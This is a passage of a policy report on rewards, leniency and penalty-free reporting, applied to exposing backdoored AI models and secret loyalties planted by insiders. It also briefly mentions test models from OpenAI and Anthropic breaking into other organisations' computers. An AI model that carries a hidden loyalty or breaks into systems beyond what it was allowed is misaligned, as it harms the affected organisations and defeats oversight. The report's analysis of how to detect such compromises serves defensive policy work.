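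The amounts have also varied widely from year to year. The first total below comes from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the figures for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | over $255 million | about $5.4 million |
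| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million | about $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million | about $2.4 million |

A few very large awards probably pull these averages up, so a typical recipient gets less. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Smoak thinks the SEC has become stingier with awards but still strongly supports the programme.

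Such swings can lower a whistleblower's estimate of q. A person deciding in January 2026 whether to speak up would have read about a run of denials and the lowest annual total since 2017. They could not have known that the year would end with more awards than either of the previous two.

### The antitrust programme and the Postal Service

In July 2025 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes price-fixing and bid-rigging, began a rewards programme with the US Postal Service. It pays whistleblowers 15 to 30% of the money recovered when their original information leads to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million.

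The first award came on 29 January 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the case concerned EBLOCK, a company that runs online auctions of used cars. In 2020 EBLOCK bought a rival auction platform whose employees were conspiring with another firm. They let that firm see other buyers' confidential bids and agreed with it on the maximum either would bid for a car. They also commissioned software that placed fake bids in the names of real dealerships, to push up prices when the conspirators resold their cars. EBLOCK did not act immediately to stop the scheme and later agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine to settle the charges. The whistleblower received $1 million, about 30% of the fine, which is about the most the programme allows.

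Congress has not given the Antitrust Division a rewards statute of its own, so the programme relies on the Postal Service's power to pay for information about crimes "affecting the Postal Service, its revenues, or property". In the EBLOCK case, the link between a used-car cartel and the post was that the conspirators had sent documents through the US mail. A law firm's alert, *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), concludes that routine mailings connected with a scheme can be enough. Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026) also expects officials to interpret the requirement liberally, to attract as many reports as possible.

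Officials who want to reward reports about AI might similarly borrow an existing legal power instead of waiting for Congress, but that power would determine which reports they could pay for. A power limited to crimes involving the mail, for example, might not cover an engineer who gives a model a secret loyalty, because the engineer works on the company's own servers and has no reason to mail anything.

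The Justice Department has spoken of a "frenzy" of potential whistleblowers since the launch, according to Arnold & Porter. One award is too little evidence to tell how many of them would have stayed silent without the money. The department also hopes that the rewards will press companies to confess sooner, because the first cartel member to confess may escape prosecution, and an employee can now report the cartel before the company does.

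### Evidence that money changes behaviour

Beri and Baker have weaker evidence for rewards than for the dangers of speaking up. Their 30 cases, which supplied the first section's figures on motives and retaliation, came from two lists, one from the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, and the other from Wikipedia. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

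Some of the eight people with financial motives hoped for money from their own employer, as an auditor might if they expected to profit from finding wrongdoing. Money could have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme and was not an employee of Madoff's firm. Grudges were more common than financial motives and appeared in at least a third of cases.

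These numbers are weak evidence of how well rewards work, because only four people used a channel that could have paid them. Three of them brought claims under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Two of those three succeeded.

The sample leaves out people who kept quiet and people whose warnings had no effect. Beri and Baker noted what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent, but that information was too sparse to publish. Because the cases are famous, the sample probably also understates the role of money. An informant who reports through a lawyer, collects an award and never gives an interview will not appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

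Comparisons between industries offer more direct evidence. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so its employees can often sue under the False Claims Act and claim a share of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large and in the direction we would expect if rewards encourage employees to expose fraud.

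Researchers have studied whether companies behave better when their employees can earn an award from the SEC programme. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tentatively concludes that the programme has reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance departments. It also calls the effect on lawbreaking understudied. Such deterrence would be valuable in AI, because deterring an executive from ordering a secret loyalty achieves more than exposing it after the system's release. It would also be hard to measure, because there is no record of the backdoors people decide not to plant.

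Experiments can isolate the effect of money, and a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. But participants do not risk a career or a $2 million shareholding, so the experiments are better evidence that money has some effect than of how much an AI company's engineer would need to come forward.

The experiments disagree about whether offering money weakens moral motives, an effect called crowding out. In one, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo let participants report conduct that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Rewards increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the influence of other people's approval or disapproval.

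Field evidence also suggests that moral motives persist when people are offered money. Beri and Baker point to a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. All stood to gain a share of any recovery, yet their main stated motives were integrity, justice and altruism. People who have claimed large sums have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way, so the study shows more clearly that financial and moral motives can coexist than which mattered more.

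The disclosure condition suggests that crowding out is mostly a danger for small rewards. If a clear conscience is worth $300,000 to an engineer and the offer of money halves that value, a reward with a 50% chance of payment has to exceed $300,000 to make up for the $150,000 loss. A reward of $50,000 would make this engineer less likely to speak up, while one of $4 million would easily outweigh the loss.

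### The size of reward an AI engineer would need

An engineer who would lose $2 million by speaking, about as much as Kokotajlo put at risk, might think a valid report has a 50% chance of earning a reward. Assuming for simplicity that the engineer places no value on a clear conscience and faces no penalty, the reward must be at least $4 million to cover the expected loss. If the reward is 30% of the sanction, the sanction must reach about $13.3 million.

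| Chance of payment | Reward needed | Sanction needed at 30% | Sanction needed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 million | $13.3 million | $40 million |
| 25% | $8 million | $26.7 million | $80 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $66.7 million | $200 million |

The average SEC award in fiscal 2025 and 2026 would have been too small for this engineer even at a 50% chance. Paying a lawyer a third of the award would raise the reward needed in the first row to $6 million and the sanction to $20 million. If the engineer valued the moral satisfaction of speaking at $1 million, the reward needed would fall to $2 million before legal fees, and a sanction of $6.7 million could fund it.

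Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act pays rewards, so their fines can only be used to estimate what a reward programme attached to such laws could pay. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $5 billion, the maximum fine is $150 million, and a reward of 10% to 30% of that would be $15 million to $45 million. Even if the fine were a tenth of the maximum, a 30% reward would be $4.5 million, slightly more than the engineer needs.

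A law with low fixed penalties could not support rewards on this scale. If it capped fines at $1 million per violation, the fine for a single violation would fall short of the SEC's threshold, and the authorities would have to prove 14 violations before a 30% share reached $4 million.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the fine, unless fines are big enough to make up the difference. They draw on work by the economist Givati, who found that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose, both of which are high in AI. They say the reward must always be smaller than the fine. If a $10 million fine brought a $12 million reward, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, report it and split the extra $2 million. They also advise introducing rewards gradually, since companies might use a very generous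 programme as a reason to resist audits.

Giving whistleblowers a higher percentage of the fine does not help when there is no fine. The contract evaluator in the previous section, who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, might persuade the authorities to stop the release before the company has broken any law. The evaluator would then receive no reward, even though the report could be extremely valuable. If a rogue employee or a foreign government planted a backdoor, the developer is a victim, and the culprit may be out of reach or unable to pay. Rewards based on fines suit cases in which a rich company has broken the law and the authorities can prove it.

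Awards set as a percentage of the penalty can also encourage delay. Penalties tend to grow with the harm done, so a whistleblower may gain by waiting. The SEC discourages this by cutting awards for late reports, but a cut of a few percentage points may not offset a fine that has doubled. Waiting could be especially harmful with a secret loyalty, because a model might pass it on to its successors. A programme for AI would probably have to pay fixed sums for early reports that investigators can confirm, whether or not a fine follows.

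Some people at AI companies may already qualify for rewards. An employee who can show that a developer misled investors about a safety failure could report it to the SEC. A developer that knowingly sold a compromised model to a federal agency might face a claim under the False Claims Act. Both rewards depend on financial deception, so they would not cover reports about a company that released a dangerous model but was frank with its investors and customers.

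### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in Congress, would reward people who report violations of American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The bill is the closest Congress has come to paying for information about AI. Smuggling a chip does not compromise a model, but enforcement poses a similar problem because the authorities depend on people inside the supply chain to report violations.

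In the largest known case, Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American sanctions, used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The violation emerged in an unusual way, when TechInsights, an independent firm, took apart a Huawei chip and recognised TSMC's work. By the time TSMC told the American authorities, millions of chips had already reached China, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

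The bill would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected when their original information leads to penalties above $1 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation. Foreigners could collect rewards, which matters because most violations happen abroad. The bureau can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $100 million shipment could bring a reward of up to $60 million. IAPS calculates that the people who discovered the Huawei case could have earned $300 million if TSMC had paid a $1 billion fine.

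The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, its sponsors announced (Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*; Senator Mark Warner, 2026). In June, a House sponsor proposed adding a version of it to a larger bill (Kean, *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, 2026).

IAPS supports the programme but sees a serious limit to it. Chip smuggling often involves small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. The bureau may need a foreign government's help to penalise these resellers, and they may not be able to pay a large fine. A whistleblower who expects the bureau to collect nothing has little financial reason to report. The programme should work better against large server builders and distributors, many of which are based in the United States.

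Some people report smuggling without any prospect of a reward. In March 2025 an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over AI servers worth $390 million. IAPS reasonably treats the tip as evidence that insiders are willing to speak, but it could equally suggest that a secure anonymous channel would bring in some of the same reports for less money than rewards.

Rewards are also easier to set up for reports about chips than for reports about models. Authorities can base a fine on the price of a shipment, and investigators can check a serial number or a customs record. Because there is no comparable way to price a backdoor, a law that rewarded reports of compromised models would need another basis for the fine, such as the developer's revenue. It would also need investigators who could confirm the compromise.

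### Employers' objections

Companies have long argued that rewards encourage employees to make false or exaggerated claims. The SEC requires whistleblowers to declare under oath that their information is true, and it pays only after a case succeeds. It can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, as it did to five claimants in fiscal 2025. False reports still take up staff time. For example, two people send thousands of tips a year.

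Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters much less than how often they succeed. If false reports regularly led to fines, a company would expect to pay whether or not it obeyed the law, so it would have less reason to obey. The company still has an incentive to comply as long as investigators reject nearly all false reports.

That reply holds only if investigators can tell true reports from false ones, which is harder with a model than with a set of accounts. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, for instance, got only weak evidence of a loyalty even when they knew whom the model favoured. Testing the model might therefore fail to clear a developer falsely accused of hiding a loyalty, or to prove an honest accuser's charge. An AI programme could reduce both problems by paying only for evidence that investigators can check independently, such as poisoned training files, access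 logs or messages between the people involved.

Employers also fear that staff will go to the government with problems the company could have fixed. This concern is serious for backdoors, because the developer can withdraw the model faster than any regulator can. The record in finance is fairly reassuring. IAPS report that three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried internal channels. The SEC also pays employees whose internal complaint leads the company to report itself, so they do not have to reach the regulator before their employer does. The same rule would suit AI companies, except when the people running the internal channel are the suspects.

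A reward might also tempt someone to create the violation they report. IAPS consider this highly unlikely for chip smuggling, because the reward comes out of the wrongdoer's penalty, so a smuggler who staged an offence would be paying for their own reward. This argument is weaker inside an AI company, where an engineer could plant a backdoor, pretend to discover it and claim a share of the penalty imposed on the employer for poor security. Under the SEC's rules, sanctions for misconduct that the whistleblower planned do not count towards an award. This would deny the engineer an award, but only if investigators could work out who had planted the backdoor.

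## Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

An accomplice who earns a cash reward by reporting a crime can still go to prison for taking part in it. Leniency removes this risk by cancelling the penalty for a wrongdoer who confesses and helps the authorities catch the others. Competition authorities have used it for decades against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers.

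### From one application a year to two a month

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division has offered leniency since 1978, but for the first 15 years it received an average of only about one application a year, according to *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades* (Hammond, 2010). None of those applications exposed an international cartel or a large domestic one. Hammond was in charge of the division's criminal enforcement when he wrote the paper.

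In August 1993 the division made three changes. Leniency became automatic for a company that met the conditions and confessed before any investigation began. A company could also qualify after an investigation had started. The division also promised not to prosecute any officer, director or employee who came forward with the company and cooperated. Applications rose nearly twenty-fold, to roughly two a month by 2005.

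Penalties also rose steeply in those years, so the new terms don't fully explain the programme's success. The average corporate fine for an antitrust crime was just under $320,000 in 1991. In 1996 the food company Archer Daniels Midland paid $100 million, and in 1999 Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to pay $500 million for leading a cartel in vitamins. A Swiss executive in the same cartel became the first foreigner to accept an American prison sentence for international price-fixing. Hammond attributes the programme's success to severe penalties, fear of detection and predictable treatment together.

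The European Commission adopted its first leniency notice in 1996. Hammond thinks it had the same defect as the original American policy, which was that companies could not predict how officials would treat them. The Commission revised it in 2002 and again in 2006. By then 24 of the 27 EU member states had programmes of their own or were about to. Spain's opened in June 2008, and cartel members were queuing outside the authority's offices a week beforehand, according to Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer* *Cartels?*

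The Commission came to depend on these confessions. All but two of the investigations behind its cartel decisions between 2006 and 2017 began with a company seeking immunity, according to a review cited in *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023).

### Holding a place in the queue

Only one company per conspiracy can get leniency in the United States. Richard Powers, a former deputy head of the Antitrust Division, warned that companies had missed it by days or even hours. The European Commission also gives full immunity only to the first company, but it can reduce the fines of later ones that provide useful evidence.

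If only the first company to confess receives leniency, a company that has just found suspicious emails could lose its chance to a rival while it investigates what its staff did. The United States addresses this with a marker, which holds the company's place during the investigation. To get one, the company must identify itself and the industry, describe the general nature of the conduct, and report that it has found some evidence of its own crime. No other member of the conspiracy can obtain a marker while the first one lasts.

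If the company then supplies enough information, the division issues a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes only after the investigation and any prosecutions have ended, so the company has a reason to keep cooperating for years. According to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, an applicant must also report promptly after discovering the crime, confess fully, and do its best to compensate victims and repair the harm. An applicant that coerced others into the cartel, or was clearly its leader or originator, does not qualify.

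Until April 2022, a company seeking leniency had to end the illegal conduct quickly but did not have to report it quickly, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. A company could therefore stop, say nothing and apply only if it seemed likely to be caught. Officials now want companies to apply for a marker before they finish their internal investigation, and one official repeated this advice in the third quarter of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

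A company that confesses before an investigation begins also protects its current staff, provided they cooperate. If it applies later, the division can decide whether to protect them. Employees can also apply on their own, as long as the division has heard nothing about the conduct from anyone else. A company therefore competes with its own employees, as well as with other cartel members, to confess first.

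Confessing first does not help an applicant that withholds evidence. In 2021, the Austrian construction company Strabag had its fine reduced to €45.4 million for cooperating in a cartel case. New information then suggested that it had concealed important facts, and in 2023 Austria's Supreme Court ordered a review that exposed it to a fine of €181.5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *Immunity and leniency pipeline continues general decline*.

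### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms run a cartel, and each would earn another $15 million if both stayed silent. If the authorities discover the cartel, each firm pays a $100 million fine but keeps the $15 million. The first firm to confess pays no fine, but its confession ends the cartel before either firm earns anything more.

If a firm is certain that the other will stay silent, its payoff is 0 from confessing and 15 − 100p from staying silent, where p is the chance of discovery. It does better by confessing only if p exceeds 15%.

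Leniency from the authorities does not usually protect a firm from its customers, who can sue for what the cartel cost them. If every exposed firm, including the one that confesses, owes $10 million in damages, confession yields −10 and silence yields 15 − 110p. The threshold rises to 25/110, or about 23%. The firm is considerably more willing to risk staying silent, even though the damages are fairly small, because confessing makes them certain.

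In the United States, customers can claim three times their loss. If the confessing firm had to pay $30 million like the other members, the threshold would be about 35%. A 2004 law limits a leniency recipient's damages to the loss itself, while the other members still owe triple, which would lower the threshold to about 19%.

Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined criminal cartel cases from 1993 to 2010 and found little change in the number of applicants after 2004, not the marked increase this example would lead us to expect. But more of the successful applicants revealed crimes the division had not known about. Legislators would want this effect most, since a firm already under investigation has strong reasons to confess anyway.

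The next table no longer assumes that the firm trusts its partner, and it leaves out damages for simplicity. If both firms confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each loses $50 million on average.

| | The other firm stays silent | The other firm confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 15 − 100p | −100 |
| **Confess** | 0 | −50 |

With a 5% chance of discovery, mutual silence is worth $10 million to each firm, and two firms that trusted each other would never confess. But a firm that stays silent while its partner confesses loses $100 million. If r is the chance that the partner will confess, confession is the better choice when

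50r > (1 − r)(15 − 100p)

The left side is what a firm saves by confessing if its partner also confesses, and the right side is what it loses by confessing if its partner would have kept quiet. At a 5% chance of discovery, r needs to be only about 17%.

| Chance of discovery (p) | Fear of betrayal (r) that makes confession pay | The same, with $10 million in damages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 33% |
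| 5% | 17% | 28% |
| 10% | 9% | 22% |
| 15% | 0% | 15% |

Each firm knows that the other is making the same calculation. A firm that expects its partner to stay loyal may still confess because it suspects that the partner does not trust it to do the same. Hammond describes an emergency meeting of a five-member cartel at which one member is absent and isn't returning calls. He may have gone to the prosecutors or missed his plane, and the other four have to decide how long to wait. The division's new cash rewards for informants add to the suspicion because an informant need not be a cartel member.

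### Whether leniency reduces the number of cartels

Researchers can count only the cartels that are discovered, so a large number of confessions does not prove that leniency works. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to infer leniency's effect on all cartels from the pattern of discoveries. He compared the criminal charges that the Antitrust Division filed before and after the 1993 reform, over a 20-year span. Discoveries rose immediately and then fell back to their earlier level. Miller attributes this to the division catching a larger share of a shrinking number of cartels. Using a model, he estimates that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%.

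The jump in discoveries is hard to explain without leniency, and it remained when Miller controlled for the division's budget, its fines and the business cycle. The estimate of deterrence is weaker because, as Lapenta points out, it assumes that discovered cartels resemble undiscovered ones. Discoveries would also have risen and then fallen if the reform had exposed the careless cartels and led the rest to hide better.

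Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, found less favourable results for the Commission's 1996 notice. Among about 60 cartels that the Commission penalised between 1990 and 2003, leniency brought officials more information and shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but Brenner found no evidence that it made cartels less stable. Both studies may be right, because Brenner measured the early European policy, whose terms were too uncertain to give firms much reason to hurry to confess. The American policy had also achieved little before it offered certainty.

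Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the experimenter sees every agreement. In *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008), Hinloopen and Soetevent had groups of three participants set prices repeatedly for identical goods. The participants could agree on a price, at the risk of a fine. When the rules allowed leniency, fewer groups formed cartels, and those that did broke down sooner because members undercut the agreed price more often.

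Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pairs for *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012). Leniency again discouraged cartels from forming, but those that survived were more stable. Harrington and Chang report that other experiments have also found higher prices in cartels that form despite leniency. This may be because only pairs who trust each other a good deal go ahead when betraying a partner carries so little penalty.

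*Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), another experiment by the same team, is directly relevant to secrets that outsiders can hardly ever discover. It varied the size of the fine and the chance that the authorities would find the cartel unaided. With leniency available, a high fine deterred cartels even when that chance was zero, and the participants seemed to be afraid of each other. This agrees with the first row of the table above, where a firm facing no outside detection should still confess if it thinks betrayal is more than 23% likely. But laboratory participants are strangers, whereas executives who have colluded for ten years know each other well and may have no reason to start doubting each other without an outside threat.

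### How leniency could produce more cartels

Most theoretical models of leniency assume that the authority pursues cases without a leniency applicant as vigorously as it did before it offered leniency. Harrington and Chang dropped this assumption and found that leniency could increase the number of cartels, even when many firms applied for it.

In their model, industries form cartels, which last until they collapse, a member confesses or the authority wins a case against them. If no member confesses, the chance that a cartel pays a penalty is the chance that the authority hears of it, multiplied by the share of such reports it investigates and the share of those investigations it wins. The authority accepts every leniency application and always wins the resulting cases, but they take up staff time, so it wins fewer of the others.

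The two-firm example shows how this could backfire. Suppose the authority hears of 20% of cartels, investigates all of them and wins 80% of the cases. A silent cartel then faces a 16% chance of punishment, just enough to make each firm confess even if it trusts its partner. If leniency cases take up so much time that the authority wins only 60% of its other cases, the chance falls to 12%, and firms that trust each other will stay silent.

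The harm is greatest when penalties are low and a leniency case takes nearly as much work as any other. Many of the confessions may come from cartels that were about to collapse anyway, and handling them leaves the authority less time to pursue the stable ones. Harrington and Chang acknowledge that an authority could avoid the problem if it chose its cases purely to minimise the number of cartels, since it could always go back to what it did before. They doubt that real authorities choose cases this way, because an authority's superiors can see its convictions but not the cartels that never formed.

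### The fall in applications

Between 2015 and 2021, leniency applications fell by 58% in the mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and by 65% across all 51 jurisdictions with complete data. Covid-19 explains only part of this fall. Lapenta, of the OECD, calculates that the average number of applications in 2019 was already 42% below that of 2015.

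The most encouraging explanation is that there were fewer cartels left to report. Lapenta considers this too optimistic, citing American and European studies which suggest that the share of cartels escaping detection is high and has barely changed for decades. Those studies rest on strong assumptions, however, and the record fines of 2016 to 2018 may have deterred some companies from colluding.

Many lawyers blame private lawsuits for the decline in leniency applications, and the 23% threshold in the example shows why. A 2014 EU directive made it easier for victims of cartels to claim damages, and applications then fell in most of the nine countries that Lapenta examined. In some, though, the decline had begun before the new rules took effect. Applications also fell over the period in the United States, where the law on damages had not recently changed. An experiment by Bodnar and colleagues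 (2021) found that the prospect of damages reduced confessions noticeably, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

Harrington and Chang's model offers another explanation, in which authorities came to rely on confessions and neglected their own detective work, which would leave companies with less to fear from staying silent. This fits the OECD data, where applications tend to be few in a programme's early years, peak between its twelfth and twenty-fourth year, and then decline. But a programme that deterred cartels as it matured would produce the same pattern.

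Confessing has probably become harder as well. An applicant may have to reconstruct events from years ago, interview former employees and deal with authorities in several countries at once. In a survey from 2019 and 2020, 17% of practitioners and 13% of regulators named this burden as the main reason for the decline. The threat of prison could increase or reduce applications, since it gives executives more to gain from a pardon but also more reason to police each other. Applications fell in Australia in the four years after it introduced prison sentences for cartel members in 2009, whereas the American programme flourished with such sentences in place.

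Lapenta thinks no single cause is sufficient, and the data can't separate them. The later figures make the causes even harder to identify. According to the OECD, whose figures exclude the United States, applications grew by 12% in 2021, 23% in 2022 and 58% in 2023, then fell by 20% in 2024. The 2023 total of 383 was the highest since 2016 (OECD, 2025). Compounding the annual changes puts applications in 2024 still more than a third below their 2015 level.

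Several governments changed their leniency policies during the recovery. The law firm Linklaters lists reforms in India, the United States, Canada and Australia since February 2024. In October 2025 Britain widened the difference in treatment between the first company to confess before an investigation and those that confess later. Confessing first can still spare a company a very large fine. In a recent European case on car batteries, the immunity applicant avoided a fine of about $1.13 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

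### Leniency for compromises of AI systems

The US Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* covers only price-fixing, bid-rigging and the division of markets, so someone who had helped to plant a backdoor could not use it. Whether a similar programme would work for AI depends mainly on how many people are guilty. In *Cracking Cartels With Leniency Programs*, Hammond (2005) told an OECD meeting that leniency "would make no sense for most other offenses". He reasoned that a cartel is a conspiracy, so prosecutors who pardon one member can still convict the rest.

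A saboteur who acts alone has no partner who might confess first. If an engineer who planted a backdoor alone had as much at stake as a firm in the example, a full pardon would become attractive only when the engineer put the chance of discovery above 15%. An engineer who knows how poorly audits detect secret loyalties might put that chance near zero, and would then see little benefit in a pardon.

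Hammond's objection to pardoning the only culprit is weaker here than in ordinary crime. A prosecutor who pardons a lone burglar gets nothing in return, but a confession that reveals a backdoor might prevent a disaster, which could easily be worth one lost conviction. A standing promise of leniency would be riskier, because it would make sabotage safer to attempt. Someone could plant a backdoor, sell it and confess only when colleagues became suspicious. The American rule that officials must not already know of the crime would exclude people who confessed too late, but someone watching the investigation from inside the company could still confess in time.

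A company that has acted alone already has a different kind of incentive to confess. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a single policy to encourage companies to report their own crimes in every field except antitrust, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The policy does not depend on a race between conspirators, so it lacks the pressure that a race creates.

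Leniency is more likely to work against a ring of insiders. Suppose several engineers and a manager have trained a secret loyalty into a model. If each has an independent 5% chance of confessing in a given year, a member of a ring of three faces about a 10% chance that at least one of the others will confess. In a ring of ten, that chance is 37%. Large rings should therefore be fragile, and a published offer of leniency would make them more fragile, because each member would know that the others had read it.

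The organisers would presumably respond by keeping the ring small and choosing people who trusted each other. Cartel members have little reason to trust each other, since they are business rivals who have cheated their customers together. Engineers who serve the same government or believe in the same cause may be much more loyal. The large fines that produced distrust among strangers in the 2015 experiment might have little effect on them.

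Excluding the ringleader from leniency would also matter more in a small group. If a manager recruits one engineer, only the engineer can escape punishment by confessing. The manager still has to worry that the engineer will confess, but the engineer has no need to hurry because the manager cannot credibly threaten to confess first. Letting ringleaders qualify would give both of them a reason to confess first, but it would mean pardoning the person most responsible if the manager did so. That might be acceptable if it exposed a backdoor in a widely used model.

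Proving that a ring backdoored a model could be easier than proving a cartel, because the developer is usually a victim and can search its own records once someone tells it which training files to check. A marker, which holds a confessor's place in line while they gather evidence, would need a shorter deadline than in a cartel case because the model might be in use during that time. Officials could require the confessor to identify the affected model and the backdoor's trigger on the first day and give the rest of the account later.

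Leniency is valuable only to someone who expects punishment, and American computer-crime law may not cover insiders who subvert a model. If a lawyer tells conspirators that they would probably be acquitted, they have little reason to confess in exchange for immunity. Congress would have to make the conduct clearly criminal for an offer of leniency to be useful.

Companies that jointly hide a failure are the closest match to a cartel. For example, two developers might discover that they had trained their models on the same poisoned data and agree to keep quiet. Discovery is probably more likely here than for a backdoor known to one person, because each competitor would gain if the other took the blame and outside researchers could test both models.

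Whether a company confesses first depends heavily on the size of the fine. If silence is worth $15 million to each of two companies and the maximum fine is $1 million, neither would confess first even if discovery were certain. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of $150 million for a company with a turnover of $5 billion. Leaving damages aside, a company facing that fine would have reason to confess once the chance of discovery exceeded 10%. Customers' claims could raise that threshold considerably, since a developer that admitted to selling a compromised model might face lawsuits from thousands of businesses. Legislators could limit the first confessor's liability, as Congress did for cartels, but customers would then bear more of the loss unless the other companies could pay.

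The law would also have to distinguish wrongful concealment from reasonable delay, since companies that share a flaw may have good reasons to repair it quietly before attackers learn of it. It could do this by requiring companies to tell a regulator within a fixed time, so that only those that missed the deadline would need leniency.

An AI regulator would run into Harrington and Chang's problem sooner than an antitrust authority would, because few people can investigate a frontier model. If the first confessions took up all their time, companies that had kept quiet would be safer than before. When several companies share a flaw, the regulator would also need information from each of them, since each might have a different version to repair. The European system, which gives later applicants smaller discounts, suits this situation better than the American rule, which gives the second company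 no leniency for its evidence.

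## Penalty-free incident reports in aviation and at AI companies

Leniency programmes are for people who knew they were breaking the law. Many dangerous failures start as honest mistakes, and whoever makes one may hide it for fear of being fined or losing a licence. To reduce this fear, American aviation authorities have promised since the 1970s, within limits, not to punish people who report their own errors. AI companies had no such promise in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies are now under investigation.

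### How pilots report their own mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, started its reporting programme in April 1975. It decided that it would learn more if another organisation collected the reports, so in August it signed an agreement with the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

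Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. A strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's staff can use if they have questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to the reporter without keeping a copy. They also delete everything else in the report that could identify the people involved. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly passes the anonymised information to the FAA. The FAA has promised not to ask for the original reports and, except in cases of crimes or accidents, not to use them against anyone. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

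A pilot needs the returned strip if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from a controller who saw the plane at the wrong altitude. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the pilot is unqualified. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, without removing the names.

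Reporting to NASA does not make the FAA more likely to identify a pilot, whereas a cartel member who confesses gives up the chance of escaping notice. In the disclosure condition, the pilot's C is small, just the time it takes to fill in a form, and filing avoids an expected penalty of pS. If a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000 and the chance of discovery is 5%, filing saves the pilot an expected $500.

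The waiver benefits pilots less when a mistake is less likely to be discovered. Pilots therefore have the strongest selfish reason to report mistakes that someone else may have noticed. When nobody else could know about a mistake, the waiver gives the pilot almost no reason to report it, and the system depends on the pilot's conscience.

### Evidence from aviation and other industries

Boldmethod, a website for pilots, says the system has received more than 1.5 million reports, which would average at least 30,000 a year. The waiver did not prompt all of them. A NASA presentation (2021) shows that the system also takes in reports from separate programmes for airline staff and controllers, and the FAA's waiver does not apply to controllers who report through theirs.

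The large number of reports is good evidence that people trust the system. It is much harder to tell how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, warning equipment and training have improved over the same period. The number of reports does not show how safe flying is either, because it can rise when pilots make more mistakes or become more willing to admit them.

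People still file reports in large numbers even though the waiver has many exclusions, which suggests that a reporting system can work without complete immunity. When the FAA proposed cutting back the protection in 1979, opponents told Congress that safety would suffer.

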